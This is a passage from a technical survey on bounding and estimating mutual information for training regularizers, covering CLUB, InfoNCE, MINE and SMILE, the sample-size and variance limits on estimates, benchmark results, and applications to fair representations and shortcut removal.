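Cheng and colleagues compared bounds for minimizing mutual information in two experiments. In the first, they limited the information a digit classifier's representation held about the image. Error rates were 1.17–1.29% with the three lower bounds and 1.06–1.12% with the versions of CLUB. In the second, they adapted a classifier to an unlabelled set of images by separating information about what an image shows from information about which set it came from. In one pairing of digit datasets, accuracy was 83.3–88.4% with the lower bounds, 93.7% with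 CLUB, and only about 76% with two other upper bounds. CLUB did best in both experiments, but an upper bound that is loose or numerically unstable can do worse than a lower bound, even though a lower bound is the wrong kind to minimize.

When training raises a lower bound, the critic and the model can update together, since both are trying to increase the same number. Reducing information requires them to alternate:

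1. The model computes t for a batch of examples.
2. With the model fixed, the critic takes one or more training steps to predict b from t.
3. With the critic fixed, the model takes a step to reduce L_task + β times the bound.
4. The cycle repeats on a new batch, because the model's step has changed p(b|t).

The critic has to learn faster than the model changes. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) set the critic's learning rate to 500 times the reward model's initial rate.

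### Comparing the output with a reference

Another way to measure the influence of D is to compare the model's output with a reference distribution q(o|r) that never sees D. Multiplying and dividing by p(o|r) inside the logarithm gives

log [ p(o|d,r) / q(o|r) ] = log [ p(o|d,r) / p(o|r) ] + log [ p(o|r) / q(o|r) ].

Averaged over the data, the left side is the average KL divergence from the model's output distribution to the reference. The first term on the right averages to I(O;D|R) and the second to another KL divergence, so for any q

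E[ KL( p(o|d,r) ‖ q(o|r) ) ] = I(O;D|R) + E[ KL( p(o|r) ‖ q(o|r) ) ].

The last term is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the information. The bound is exact when q matches the model's average output for each r.

Minimizing the left side is therefore a safe way to limit information. A badly chosen q makes the penalty stricter than necessary but never hides information. The variational information bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues relies on the same identity, with different variables. To limit what a representation T keeps of the competing input R, T takes the place of the output, R takes the place of D, and nothing remains to condition on:

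E[ KL( p(t|r) ‖ m(t) ) ] = I(T;R) + KL( p(t) ‖ m(t) ).

The reference m(t) is usually a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The complete loss, with D reaching the predictor separately, is

L = E[ −log q(y|d,t) ] + β E[ KL( p(t|r) ‖ m(t) ) ].

In the original version, T encodes the whole input and the predictor sees only T.

The representation must be noisy, because a continuous T that is an exact function of a continuous R generally has infinite mutual information with it. The network therefore outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension, and training draws t as μ plus σ times a random number. Because the randomness comes from outside the network, gradients can flow through μ and σ. The penalty for each dimension is then

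½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

The penalty is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which makes t pure noise. For example, suppose R is a fair coin flip that sets μ to +1 or −1, with σ = 1. The penalty is then 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.49 bits.

This loss needs no critic to estimate the information, because the network specifies p(t|r). Alemi and colleagues varied β for a classifier of handwritten digits. The error rate rose sharply when β exceeded about 0.01, as T held less than the log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, needed to tell ten digits apart. The classifier performed best when the bound was between about 10 and 100 bits.

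Maximizing the same KL divergence is unsafe because either term on the right can increase. Suppose the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever D is, so I(O;D|R) is zero. If the reference q gives 0 a probability of 99%, the KL divergence is 2.33 bits, although the mutual information of a binary output can be at most 1 bit. Maximizing the divergence would therefore reward the model for having a bad reference. When p and q share weights, as when one network produces both by running with and without D, training can directly make q worse. Freezing q does not solve the problem, because the model can still shift its average output away from q without using D.

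A reward for information therefore needs a reference that stays close to p(o|r). The second predictor in the listening loss of Eccles and colleagues provides this reference by learning to match the receiver's average behaviour. One can also compute the average directly by giving the model several values of D with the same R and averaging the output probabilities.

### Language models as their own critics

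A language model makes that average easy to compute. It generates text one token at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token, so the product of the probabilities of the tokens it chose is the exact probability π(o|d,r) of the whole output. Poole and colleagues point out that when this conditional probability is available, its logarithm is already an optimal InfoNCE critic. For an output oᵢ written with dᵢ, and K values of D that could accompany the same R, the estimate is

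Îᵢ = log π(oᵢ|dᵢ,r) − log [ (1/K) Σₖ π(oᵢ|dₖ,r) ].

Anwar and colleagues use this formula to measure how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. They sample 16 chains of thought for each prompt and compare the probability of an answer given its own chain of thought with its average probability over all 16. If an answer has a probability of 80% given its own chain of thought and 5% given each of the other 15, the average is 9.7% and the estimate is 3.05 bits. With 16 samples, the estimate cannot exceed 4 bits. To use the estimate as a reward, they divide it by the length of the output, so that longer outputs do not automatically get a higher reward, and cap the result.

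If the average leaves out the answer's own reasoning, the formula becomes an upper bound, which in this example is log₂(0.80/0.05) = 4 bits. Poole and colleagues note that the two versions bound the mutual information from below and above without a learned critic. These bounds hold for the average over many samples, not for each answer.

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to written principles of behaviour. R is a user's query, O is the response and D is a "constitution", a short list of such principles. The model writes one response to the query under each constitution, then calculates the probability of every response under every constitution. This gives a square table with the matching pairs on the diagonal. The loss pushes probability toward the diagonal by comparing constitutions for each response and responses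 for each constitution. After three rounds, a judge model preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's for 66% of ordinary queries and 77% of harmful ones.

The estimate is not safe to maximize without limit, even when the probabilities are exact. It rises when a response becomes less likely under the other constitutions, even if the response does not follow its own constitution any better. Fränken and colleagues warn that too much optimization produces gibberish, and limit the number of updates in the early rounds to keep the model close to its starting point.

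### A batch of four, from start to finish

Reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has chosen one response over the other. Li and colleagues want the model to judge quality without relying on length. Their attribute B is 1 if the chosen response is longer than the rejected one and 0 otherwise. T is the difference between the network's internal representations of the two responses, and the critic is a small classifier. They estimate the mutual information between T and B with CLUB. Their printed loss subtracts the CLUB term, which would reward information about length, contrary to their stated aim, so the example below adds the term instead.

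To keep the arithmetic short, let T be a single number, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Suppose that training on earlier batches has produced the critic

q(b=1|t) = 1 / (1 + 4^(1−t)),

which gives a probability of 80% that the chosen response is longer when t is 2, 50% when t is 1 and 20% when t is 0. A new batch has four pairs.

| Pair | b | t | Critic's probability of b = 1 | CLUB (bits) | Ranking loss (bits) | t after one update |
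|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.18 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.18 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.44 |

For each pair, CLUB takes the log probability of the pair's own b and subtracts the average log probability of the four values of b in the batch. For pair 1, the critic gives the correct value a probability of 0.8, and log₂ 0.8 is −0.32. Two of the four values are 1 and two are 0, so the average is half of log₂ 0.8 plus half of log₂ 0.2, or −1.32. The difference for this pair is 1 bit, and the mean difference over the batch is 0.75 bits.

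The Barber–Agakov bound uses the same critic. H(B) is 1 bit, and the average log probability of the correct values is −0.49, so this bound gives 0.51 bits. Both figures are noisy estimates of averages over the whole dataset. t happens to identify the longer response in all four of these pairs, so estimating the mutual information by counting within them would give 1 bit.

The task loss is the usual ranking loss, −log₂ [1/(1 + e^(−t))], which is low when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Its mean is 0.45 bits, so with β = 0.5 the total loss is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.83 bits.

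Next the model updates while the critic stays fixed. Increasing t by a small amount changes the total loss at these rates, in bits per unit of t:

| Pair | From the ranking loss | From the CLUB penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, each | −0.04 | +0.125 | +0.08 |
| 3 | −0.18 | −0.125 | −0.31 |
| 4 | −0.10 | −0.125 | −0.22 |

For pairs 1 and 2, the penalty outweighs the ranking loss, so training lowers t. For pairs 3 and 4, where the person chose the shorter response, both terms raise t. If each t could move independently, a gradient step of size 2 would produce the values in the last column of the first table, though a real network changes them together through shared weights. The step would reduce CLUB from 0.75 to 0.40 bits, the ranking loss from 0.45 to 0.34, and the total from 0.83 to 0.54.

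The critic trains on the new values of t before the next model update. Otherwise, the model could keep lowering the penalty by continuing in the same direction until the four values of t were 0, 0, 2 and 2. The old critic would then give a CLUB value of −1 bit, which looks better than complete independence, even though t would still identify the longer response in every pair. A critic retrained on those values would reverse its predictions and give +1 bit.

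## How accurate mutual information estimates are in high dimensions

Training computes the bounds of the previous section from small batches of examples, usually with an imperfect critic. The resulting errors are small for coin flips, but two images or documents can share tens or hundreds of nats of information, and the error can then be larger than the mutual information itself.

### What a sample can guarantee

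No method can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from a realistic number of examples, as McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Their theorem covers any procedure that takes N examples of a pair (T, D) and returns a number that is at most I(T;D) with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution. If N is at least 50, then with probability at least 96% the procedure returns no more than

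2 ln N + 5 nats,

however large the true value is. The limit is 23.4 nats for 10,000 examples and 32.6 nats for a million. A guaranteed bound of 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ examples.

For example, suppose T is an exact copy of D, and D takes M equally common values with arbitrary names, so the mutual information is ln M. If M is 100 N², a sample of N examples has no repeated value about 99.5% of the time. If M is 10¹⁰⁰, the sample also has no repeats, and nothing else in it distinguishes the two cases, so the procedure must behave the same way in both. To be right when M is 100 N², it can return at most ln(100 N²), or about 2 ln N + 4.6 nats. The same limit then applies when M is 10¹⁰⁰, where the true value is about 230 nats.

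The result contradicts a theorem in the original MINE paper, according to which the number of samples needed for accurate estimates grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced the error to an inequality that requires a bound on the quantity being averaged, which is the exponential of the critic's score. The proof instead used a bound on the score itself.

The theorem does not apply to methods that give up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict T alone and another to predict T from D, then subtracting the second cross-entropy from the first. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on an entropy, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. They tested this on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables that shared 106.3 nats, training on batches of 128. The difference of entropies was 104.2 nats, compared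 with 62.0 for Donsker–Varadhan, 50.5 for NWJ, 34.6 for MINE and 4.85 for InfoNCE. These are best-case results because they used the true value to tune every method's settings. The new method also started from a model family that was right or nearly right for the data, and nobody has such a family for images.

With language models in place of Gaussians, the method gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. Shuffled pairs gave about −2.5 bits, which is close to zero, though mutual information cannot be negative. There is no other measurement to check the 120 bits against. Guaranteeing a value that high would take around 10¹⁷ article pairs, and the training set had 68,348.

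### Variance and batch size

An estimator without a guarantee can return large values, but they may vary widely from batch to batch. The ideal NWJ critic is based on the ratio r = p(t,d) / [p(t) p(d)], and the estimate includes an average of r over n shuffled pairs. Song and Ermon derive the variance of this average in three steps.

1. The average of r² over shuffled pairs equals the average of r over true pairs, because multiplying by r turns one kind of average into the other.
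2. The average of r over true pairs is at least e raised to the average of ln r, which is e^I.
3. The average of r over shuffled pairs is exactly 1, so the variance of r is at least e^I − 1, and the variance of a batch average is at least (e^I − 1)/n.

The cause is the rare shuffled pair that happens to match. Its ratio is enormous, while almost every other shuffled pair has a ratio near zero. The figures below are in nats, for a batch of 128.

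| True mutual information | Smallest possible standard deviation of NWJ | Most that InfoNCE can average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 4.85 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 4.85 |
| 20 | 1,947 | 4.85 |

When the mutual information is 10 nats, the variance is at least 172, so the typical error exceeds the quantity being estimated even with a perfect critic. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 nat would take a batch of about 22,000 at 10 nats and 485 million at 20 nats. The variance of the Donsker–Varadhan estimate grows exponentially in the same way once batches are large.

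InfoNCE estimates vary much less, but they cannot exceed log K, where K is the batch size. InfoNCE therefore also needs a batch of at least 22,000 to reach 10 nats, and its critic must then score every t against every d, or 485 million pairs.

Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, clips the critic's scores to a range from −τ to τ in the shuffled average, which removes the rare enormous values. On a benchmark where the true mutual information is known, its variance was up to nearly 100 times lower than NWJ's, with similar bias. However, the clipped quantity is no longer a lower bound on mutual information.

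### Small quantities and large ones

None of this matters much for a binary nuisance attribute. I(T;B) cannot exceed H(B), which is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, far below every limit above. The variance is also small. For an attribute with k values, the average of r over true pairs is at most k, so the variance of the batch average is at most (k − 1)/n. For a binary attribute and a batch of 128, the standard deviation is at most 0.09 nats.

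A classifier also gives an estimate with a guaranteed margin of error. If its log loss always lies between 0 and 5 nats, the inequality that McAllester and Stratos use for cross-entropies shows, with 98% confidence, that its average loss on 10,000 new examples is within 0.08 nats of the true average. The estimate of the classifier's Barber–Agakov bound on I(T;B) is then within 0.08 nats of the bound's true value.

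The barrier appears when both variables contain a lot of information, for example when T is a detailed representation of an image, or when D is a document and O is a long summary of it. An information-rich D alone does not create the barrier. If the output is one of four answers to a question about an image, I(O;D|R) is at most ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, however many pixels the image has.

Even a small amount of mutual information can be hard to estimate in high dimensions. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) hid a single number along one direction of a space with 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions and added noise in every direction. They chose these sizes to match two protein language models, which are networks trained on protein sequences, and trained critics on 7,352 examples. At the signal strength for which they give detailed results, the mutual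 information is 0.59 nats. MINE, SMILE and another clipped estimator all ranked stronger signals above weaker ones and gave similar results from run to run, but all three recovered too little of the information to pass the paper's test. A critic given the right direction recovered 93% and 99% of it.

A critic could therefore use the information, but blind search missed much of it. The researchers point out that the informed critic also worked in only one dimension, so the comparison does not show which of its two advantages mattered. Underestimating is the harmful kind of error for someone trying to remove an attribute, because it makes the removal look more successful than it was.

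### Three consistency tests

Nobody knows the true mutual information between most images, so Song and Ermon checked whether estimates follow rules that mutual information must obey. In the independence test, the estimate should be zero for independent variables. In the data processing test, the estimate should not rise when a processed copy of data already present is added. In the additivity test, the estimate for two independent pairs with the same distribution should be twice the estimate for one pair.

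The tests used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the basic setup, one variable was an image and the other was the top few rows of the same image. For the data processing test, the first variable was two copies of an image, and the second was some top rows of one copy and fewer top rows of the other. For the additivity test, the first variable was two different images, and the second was the top rows of each.

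| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | passed | passed | failed unless very few rows were visible |
| MINE | passed | failed on digits | failed unless very few rows were visible |
| SMILE | passed | passed | failed unless very few rows were visible |
| Separate generative models | failed | failed on CIFAR-10 | passed |

The critic-based methods thus did badly when mutual information was high, and the generative models did badly when it was low. In the additivity test, the critics' estimates for two image pairs approached the estimate for one pair. A regularizer with this fault would not reward a model for using the second image. Song and Ermon conclude that methods which maximize such estimates may succeed for reasons other than mutual information.

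### Dependence with a simple structure

In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) found that estimates were much more accurate when only a few underlying factors linked the two variables. They generated two sets of ten numbers that shared 4 bits of information, then passed each set through its own random neural network to produce 500 measurements. InfoNCE recovered the 4 bits almost exactly from only 256 examples, fewer than the number of measurements.

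They then spread the same 4 bits over more factors. With 100 factors, the estimate captured only part of the information even with about 100,000 examples, and with 500 factors it stayed far too low. Accuracy depended on the number of factors, not the number of measurements, because a weak link spread over many factors is hard to tell from chance. In their theory, which assumes Gaussian factors, the required number of examples grows with the square of the number of factors.

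They turned these findings into a procedure that can also report failure:

1. During training, they track the estimate on held-out data and stop where it peaks. They then report the training estimate from that moment.
2. They enlarge the critic's internal representation until the estimate stops rising.
3. They divide the data into two parts, three parts and so on up to ten, and estimate the mutual information in each part.
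4. If the estimates change along a straight line as the parts get smaller, they extend the line to an infinite dataset and give a confidence interval. If the line bends, they report that no estimate is possible.

For pairs of noisy digit images that share only their class, the true mutual information is 3.32 bits, and the procedure estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs. For photographs, the procedure worked best on top of a network already trained on many more images. Its main weakness, which Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge, is that the estimate can be wrong even when the line is straight if the critic is too limited or trains badly. They also tested the procedure only where the answer was known or tightly bounded, whereas an engineer with a new reward model would have neither the answer nor a tight bound.

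### Results from a broad benchmark

In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues published a benchmark with two families of tests. The first starts with simple distributions whose mutual information can be calculated from a formula, then distorts each variable with an invertible transformation, which leaves the true value unchanged. The second pairs real images so that they share a known amount of information. For example, two digits that are always of the same class but otherwise unrelated share ln 10, or 2.3 nats. In another version, the images share a brightness level.

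They compared three kinds of estimator. Nearest-neighbour methods such as KSG use the distances between data points. Critic-based methods include MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE. MINDE is a generative method that uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, to measure how much knowing one variable helps to remove noise from the other. The table gives the absolute errors in nats for the largest true mutual information in each image test, using the better of two versions of MINDE.

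| Data | True value | KSG | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw digits, same class | 2.3 | too slow | 0.40 | 1.36 | too slow | 0.51 |
| Raw digits, linked brightness | 5 | too slow | 2.30 | 3.49 | too slow | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 as 16 features, same class | 2.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 as 512 features, same class | 2.3 | too slow | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | unstable |

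No method was the most accurate in every test. KSG was the most accurate on the 16 features and generally did well in low dimensions, critics did best with 512 features, and MINDE had the smallest error on the brightness test at 5 nats. Compression improved accuracy the most. Critics failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 pixels but were nearly exact once another network had reduced each photograph to a short list of features. Compression works only if the features keep what the images share, which here is the class. The result is still encouraging for regularizers, because T is usually a compressed representation already.

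MINDE was also the most accurate method when mutual information was very high. For 64-dimensional Gaussian variables that shared 128 nats, it estimated about 100. Rescaling each coordinate to a uniform distribution doesn't change the true mutual information, but it lowered MINDE's estimate to 50 nats.

Foresti and colleagues list four barriers that no choice of estimator fully removes.

The number of samples required to estimate mutual information accurately grows exponentially with the mutual information. This has been argued to hold for every estimator that makes no assumptions about the distribution, and it is the same problem that McAllester and Stratos's theorem describes.

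Limited numerical precision can make mutual information estimates inaccurate. The mutual information between two Gaussian variables depends only on their correlation, but it changes extremely fast when the correlation is near 1. At a correlation of 0.999999, it is 6.56 nats, and an error of one in the sixth decimal place, about the limit of ordinary single-precision arithmetic, shifts it by roughly half a nat.

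For some distributions, mutual information estimates have high variance even with a perfect critic. Suppose two variables both take the same default value 99% of the time, and share one of a million other values the remaining 1%. Their mutual information is 0.19 nats, most of it from the rare cases. But a batch of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no rare case, and then a perfect critic averages only 0.01 nats over the true pairs. An instruction that changes the right answer in only one example in a hundred would cause similarly high variance, although the total information is small.

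A little noise can destroy a lot of information. Two variables with a correlation of 0.999999999 share 10 nats of information. Adding independent noise to each, whose standard deviation is 3% of the variable's own, reduces this to about 3.1 nats. Diffusion methods never train on perfectly clean data, so they underestimate the mutual information between variables this strongly correlated.

In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to predict mutual information directly from a set of examples, using 625,000 synthetic datasets with known answers. On types of distribution it had not seen, with 10 to 500 examples and 2 to 32 dimensions, its mean squared error was 7 to 9, compared with 35 to 43 for KSG. Its typical error was still almost 3, on true values between 0 and 40. MIST roughly passes the independence test and fails the other two. Gritsai and colleagues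 say it may need more work before it can serve as a general training objective, and they call the reliability of all such estimators during optimization an open challenge.

### Value, ranking and gradient

How much these errors matter depends on what the estimate is used for. Claiming that a representation holds less than 0.1 nats of information about a person's sex requires an accurate value. Choosing between two trained models requires only a correct ranking. Training requires a useful gradient, one that indicates which small changes to the model would raise or lower the mutual information.

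An estimator can rank models correctly even if its values are inaccurate. One that always returned half the true mutual information would rank every model correctly. Its gradient would also point in the right direction, and a larger β would make up for the gradient's smaller size. In the hidden-number experiment, the critics ranked the signals correctly even though they underestimated their mutual information.

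Rankings based on these estimates fail when the differences are small compared with the noise. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues also used real protein data to test whether a model's representation holds more information about simple effects of mutations or about effects that depend on several mutations together. Three runs of InfoNCE that differed only in their random seeds gave differences of −0.116, +0.041 and +0.091 nats, so the answer depended on the seed. InfoNCE had passed a test with a strong artificial signal, but passing such a test is little evidence that an estimator can handle weak signals. MINE and SMILE gave the same sign in all three runs, but their values depended heavily on how the researchers shuffled the pairs for evaluation. With the same trained critics, one common shuffling scheme gave only 70–74% of the value that others gave.

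They advise anyone reporting such a comparison to first measure what the estimator returns for unrelated pairs, then repeat the whole procedure at least three times and try at least two ways of shuffling. In a single check on one critic, the same code and seed gave −0.064 on one computer and +0.623 on another, so fixing the seed does not remove the need to repeat the procedure.

A useful gradient does not require an accurate value. InfoNCE's critic learns the ratio r only up to an unknown factor, which can differ between conditioning values. Ryu and colleagues fixed this by adding a "none of these" option to its multiple-choice task. The new estimates were the most accurate in their comparison, but the representations trained with them were no better for later tasks. They conclude that this kind of training works because it learns the structure of the ratio, not because it estimates mutual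 information accurately.

An inaccurate estimate can also have a poor gradient. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, by Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), argues that when two inputs share a lot of information, a network can achieve a low loss on a contrastive objective such as InfoNCE while representing only a small part of it. Suppose an image contains ten objects, each in one of eight colours, and a batch has 128 images. The colours of five objects are enough to identify the right image more than 99% of the time. The loss is then close to its minimum, so hardly any gradient remains to make the network represent the other five. A regularizer meant to make a model use a whole document could likewise lose most of its gradient once the output reveals which of 128 documents it came from.

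The MIST estimator fails consistency tests but still gives a helpful gradient. Gritsai and colleagues generated data with 32 features, two of which determined the outcome, and adjusted the features' weights to maximize the estimated information. MIST identified the two features more reliably than KSG or MINE did. However, this search adjusted only 32 weights, and training a neural network adjusts millions, which leaves many more ways to exploit the estimator's errors.

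### Training against an estimate

An estimate that is accurate for a finished model can become inaccurate when a model is trained to change it. Every estimate is the true value plus an error, and training optimizes the sum. Suppose 100 models all have a true mutual information of 0.5 nats with a nuisance attribute, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.25 on average. Choosing that model appears to halve the mutual information, but the true value is still 0.5. Gradient descent searches far more than 100 candidates, and it can reduce the estimate through the error as readily as through the true value.

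Each update to the model also makes the critic out of date, as in the batch of four. *Learning gradient-based ICA by neurally estimating mutual information* (2019) minimizes a MINE estimate to make a network's outputs independent of each other. To keep the critic current, it trains a new one from scratch for a few iterations after each training iteration of the network. This takes a lot of compute for a large model, and a few iterations may not be enough for the critic to find information in an unfamiliar form.

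Training a critic to maximize SMILE's estimate can fail because SMILE clips only the scores of shuffled pairs. If the critic gave every pair the same score c, above the clipping limit τ, the estimate would be c − τ, which grows without limit as c increases even though the critic ignores its inputs. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues note this problem, which SMILE avoids by training its critic on a separate classification task.

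Overfitting can also inflate an estimate. In experiments by Abdelaleem and colleagues, the estimate on training data rose past the true value with no visible sign of error, while the estimate on held-out data peaked and then collapsed. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) points out that the boundary between a model and its critic becomes unclear when the two train together toward the same goal. The model's last layers may function as part of the critic, so the estimate may be a poor guide to the layer that an engineer wants to use. *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) adds that training on these estimates can be unstable and lead to collapsed representations, which no longer distinguish between inputs.

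Tracking a lower and an upper estimate together is a partial safeguard. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) does this for a commercially used recommendation system. Its training penalty lowers an InfoNCE bound to remove information from a representation. To check that the true value also fell, the paper compares the upper estimate for the model trained with the penalty to the lower estimate for a model trained without it. If both bounds are valid, the information fell by at least a factor of five. However, the upper estimate relies on a learned critic, much as CLUB does, so a representation could still pass the check while containing information that the critic fails to detect.

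## Removing a protected or misleading attribute

A nuisance attribute B usually has only a few values, such as a person's sex or the colour of a printed digit, so I(T;B) is small and estimating it mostly avoids the problems that arise in high dimensions. These regularizers have also been used longest for this purpose. Zemel and colleagues began removing protected attributes from representations in 2013, and computer vision researchers later used similar penalties to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts.

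### Fair representations

Suppose a bank wants to share customer records with other firms without letting them discriminate by sex, and it cannot foresee how they will use the data. Deleting the sex column is not enough, because occupation and other columns help predict sex. Fair representation learning replaces each record with a representation T that keeps as much useful information as possible while keeping I(T;B) small, where B is the protected attribute, here sex. By the data processing inequality, no decision computed from T alone can reveal more about B than T does.

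Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, state this aim as an optimization problem. With X standing for a person's whole record, the encoder should

maximize I(X;T|B) subject to I(T;B) < ε.

Conditioning on B means the encoder gains nothing by storing what B already reveals. The researchers make the limit ε a hard constraint because they consider fairness worth a loss of useful information.

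For the first quantity, they train a decoder to reconstruct the record from T and B. This gives a Barber–Agakov bound, which rises as the reconstruction loss falls:

I(X;T|B) ≥ E[log p(x|t,b)] + H(X|B).

For the constraint they use two quantities:

C₁ = E[KL(p(t|x,b) ‖ m(t))],

C₂ = E[log q(b|t)] + H(B).

C₁, the penalty of the variational information bottleneck, is an upper bound on I(T;B). It also limits the useful information, because it bounds the sum I(T;B) + I(T;X|B). Limiting C₁ to 0.1 nats would leave T with almost no information. C₂ penalizes only information about B, but it is another Barber–Agakov lower bound, so it guarantees fairness only if the critic is perfect.

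Four earlier methods, as Song and colleagues show, optimize approximations of the same objective with fixed weights, so their users have to search for a weight that happens to meet the limit. The 2019 method adjusts the weights during training:

L = L_reconstruction + β₁(C₁ − ε₁) + β₂(C₂ − ε₂).

The critic takes ten steps to raise C₂ for each step the encoder and decoder take to lower L. Each weight grows while its limit is exceeded and shrinks once the limit is met. The paper proves that this problem has the same optimum as the constrained one if training can choose any probability distributions, a condition that real networks do not meet.

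The experiments used 1,000 German credit records, over 40,000 US census records (the Adult dataset), and over 60,000 patient records. The encoder had no access to the labels of the later prediction tasks. A single run with adjustable weights kept more useful information within the same limits than a search over 25 combinations of fixed weights. In the patient data, B combined nine age bands with two sexes, giving 18 groups. The method handled all 18, whereas two of the earlier methods can handle only two groups.

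The researchers also limited three kinds of unfairness at once on the Adult dataset. Demographic parity compares the rates of positive predictions for men and women. Equalized odds compares predictions for men and women with the same true label, and equal opportunity does so only where that label is positive. The table compares the resulting gaps with those of LAFTR, an adversarial method from 2018 that needs a separate representation for each definition of fairness.

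| Method | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable weights, all three limits | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.026 |
| LAFTR for demographic parity | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.027 |
| LAFTR for equalized odds | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| LAFTR for equal opportunity | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.022 |

LAFTR did best on whichever definition it was trained for and usually worse on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods fed their representations to different types of classifier.

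### Removal by compression

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Fair Representations by Compression*, remove B without a critic that looks for it. If the encoder computes T from X alone, the chain rule gives

I(T;B) = I(T;X) − I(T;X|B).

If the useful information I(T;X|B) stays the same, shortening the code T removes information about B. The decoder receives B separately, so T doesn't need to store it. Suppose a record X consists of B, which is 1 bit, and 3 unrelated bits. Storing everything takes 4 bits, but a code that leaves out B takes only 3 and still allows perfect reconstruction.

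In this method, T is a string of bits, and a second network predicts each bit from the ones before it. That network's cross-entropy is an upper bound on the length of the code, so it is the right kind of bound to minimize. The network and the encoder are both trained to reduce it, which avoids the instability of adversarial training.

They froze each encoder and trained new classifiers to recover B from T, using data the encoder had not seen. Compression alone reduced the classifiers' accuracy on all four datasets. On two datasets, the trade-off between hiding B and predicting the task label was better than with four other methods, and on the other two it was about as good. On the census data, compression brought women's representations 30% closer to those of their nearest male neighbours, but a similar measure for people with different incomes fell by only 8%.

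The decoder's access to B explains the apparent contradiction between this and the experiment by Adnan and colleagues, in which a network compressed its input by relying on a white patch. In an ordinary classifier, the decoder can get information about the patch only from the code, so a short code keeps the patch because it predicts the label.

### What a small value guarantees

McNamara and colleagues proved in 2017 that lowering I(T;B) lowers an upper bound on demographic disparity. To derive a bound for two groups of equal size, let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of T in the two groups, m their average, and Δ the largest gap in positive rates between the groups that any classifier using T could produce.

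1. I(T;B) equals the average of KL(p₀‖m) and KL(p₁‖m).
2. Because m lies halfway between p₀ and p₁, the largest gap between either group and the average is Δ/2.
3. Pinsker's inequality states that a KL divergence in nats is at least twice the square of the largest gap, so each of the two is at least Δ²/2.

Therefore

Δ ≤ √(2 I(T;B)).

Because the bound depends on the square root of I(T;B), even a small value can allow a large gap. With 0.02 nats, the gap can still be 20 percentage points. For example, a classifier that accepts 60% of one group and 40% of the other has this gap, and its decisions carry only 0.0201 nats about group membership. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points, I(T;B) must be below 0.00125 nats.

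If one group makes up a fraction π of the population, the same steps give Δ ≤ √(I(T;B) / (2π(1 − π))).

| I(T;B) in nats | Largest gap, groups of equal size | Largest gap, one group is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 points | 7 points |
| 0.005 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 0.02 | 20 points | 33 points |
| 0.1 | 45 points | 75 points |

A fixed limit protects the smallest minorities least. When a group makes up 1% of the data, B has only 0.056 nats of entropy in total, so a limit of 0.02 nats guarantees little.

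In the Adult experiment, women were about a third of the people, so the limit of 0.1 nats permitted a gap of up to 48 points. The measured gap was under 6 points, because the bound covers the most discriminatory classifier possible, while the measurement covers one classifier trained to predict income. Testing a finished classifier is much more precise than estimating the bound. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error of the classifier's gap is at most 1 point. An error of 0.08 nats in I(T;B), the previous section's margin for 10,000 examples, corresponds to 40 points. The bound is useful when nobody knows which classifier will use T.

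### Stopping a classifier from reading colour

In debiasing, B is a shortcut and the aim is better accuracy on new data. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim et al., 2019) coloured 60,000 handwritten digits so that each digit class had its own average colour. Individual colours vary around that average with spread σ, so a smaller σ makes colour a better clue to the digit. The 10,000 test images have random colours. The method trains a critic to predict colour from T, and uses the critic's reversed gradient to train the network to make the critic fail.

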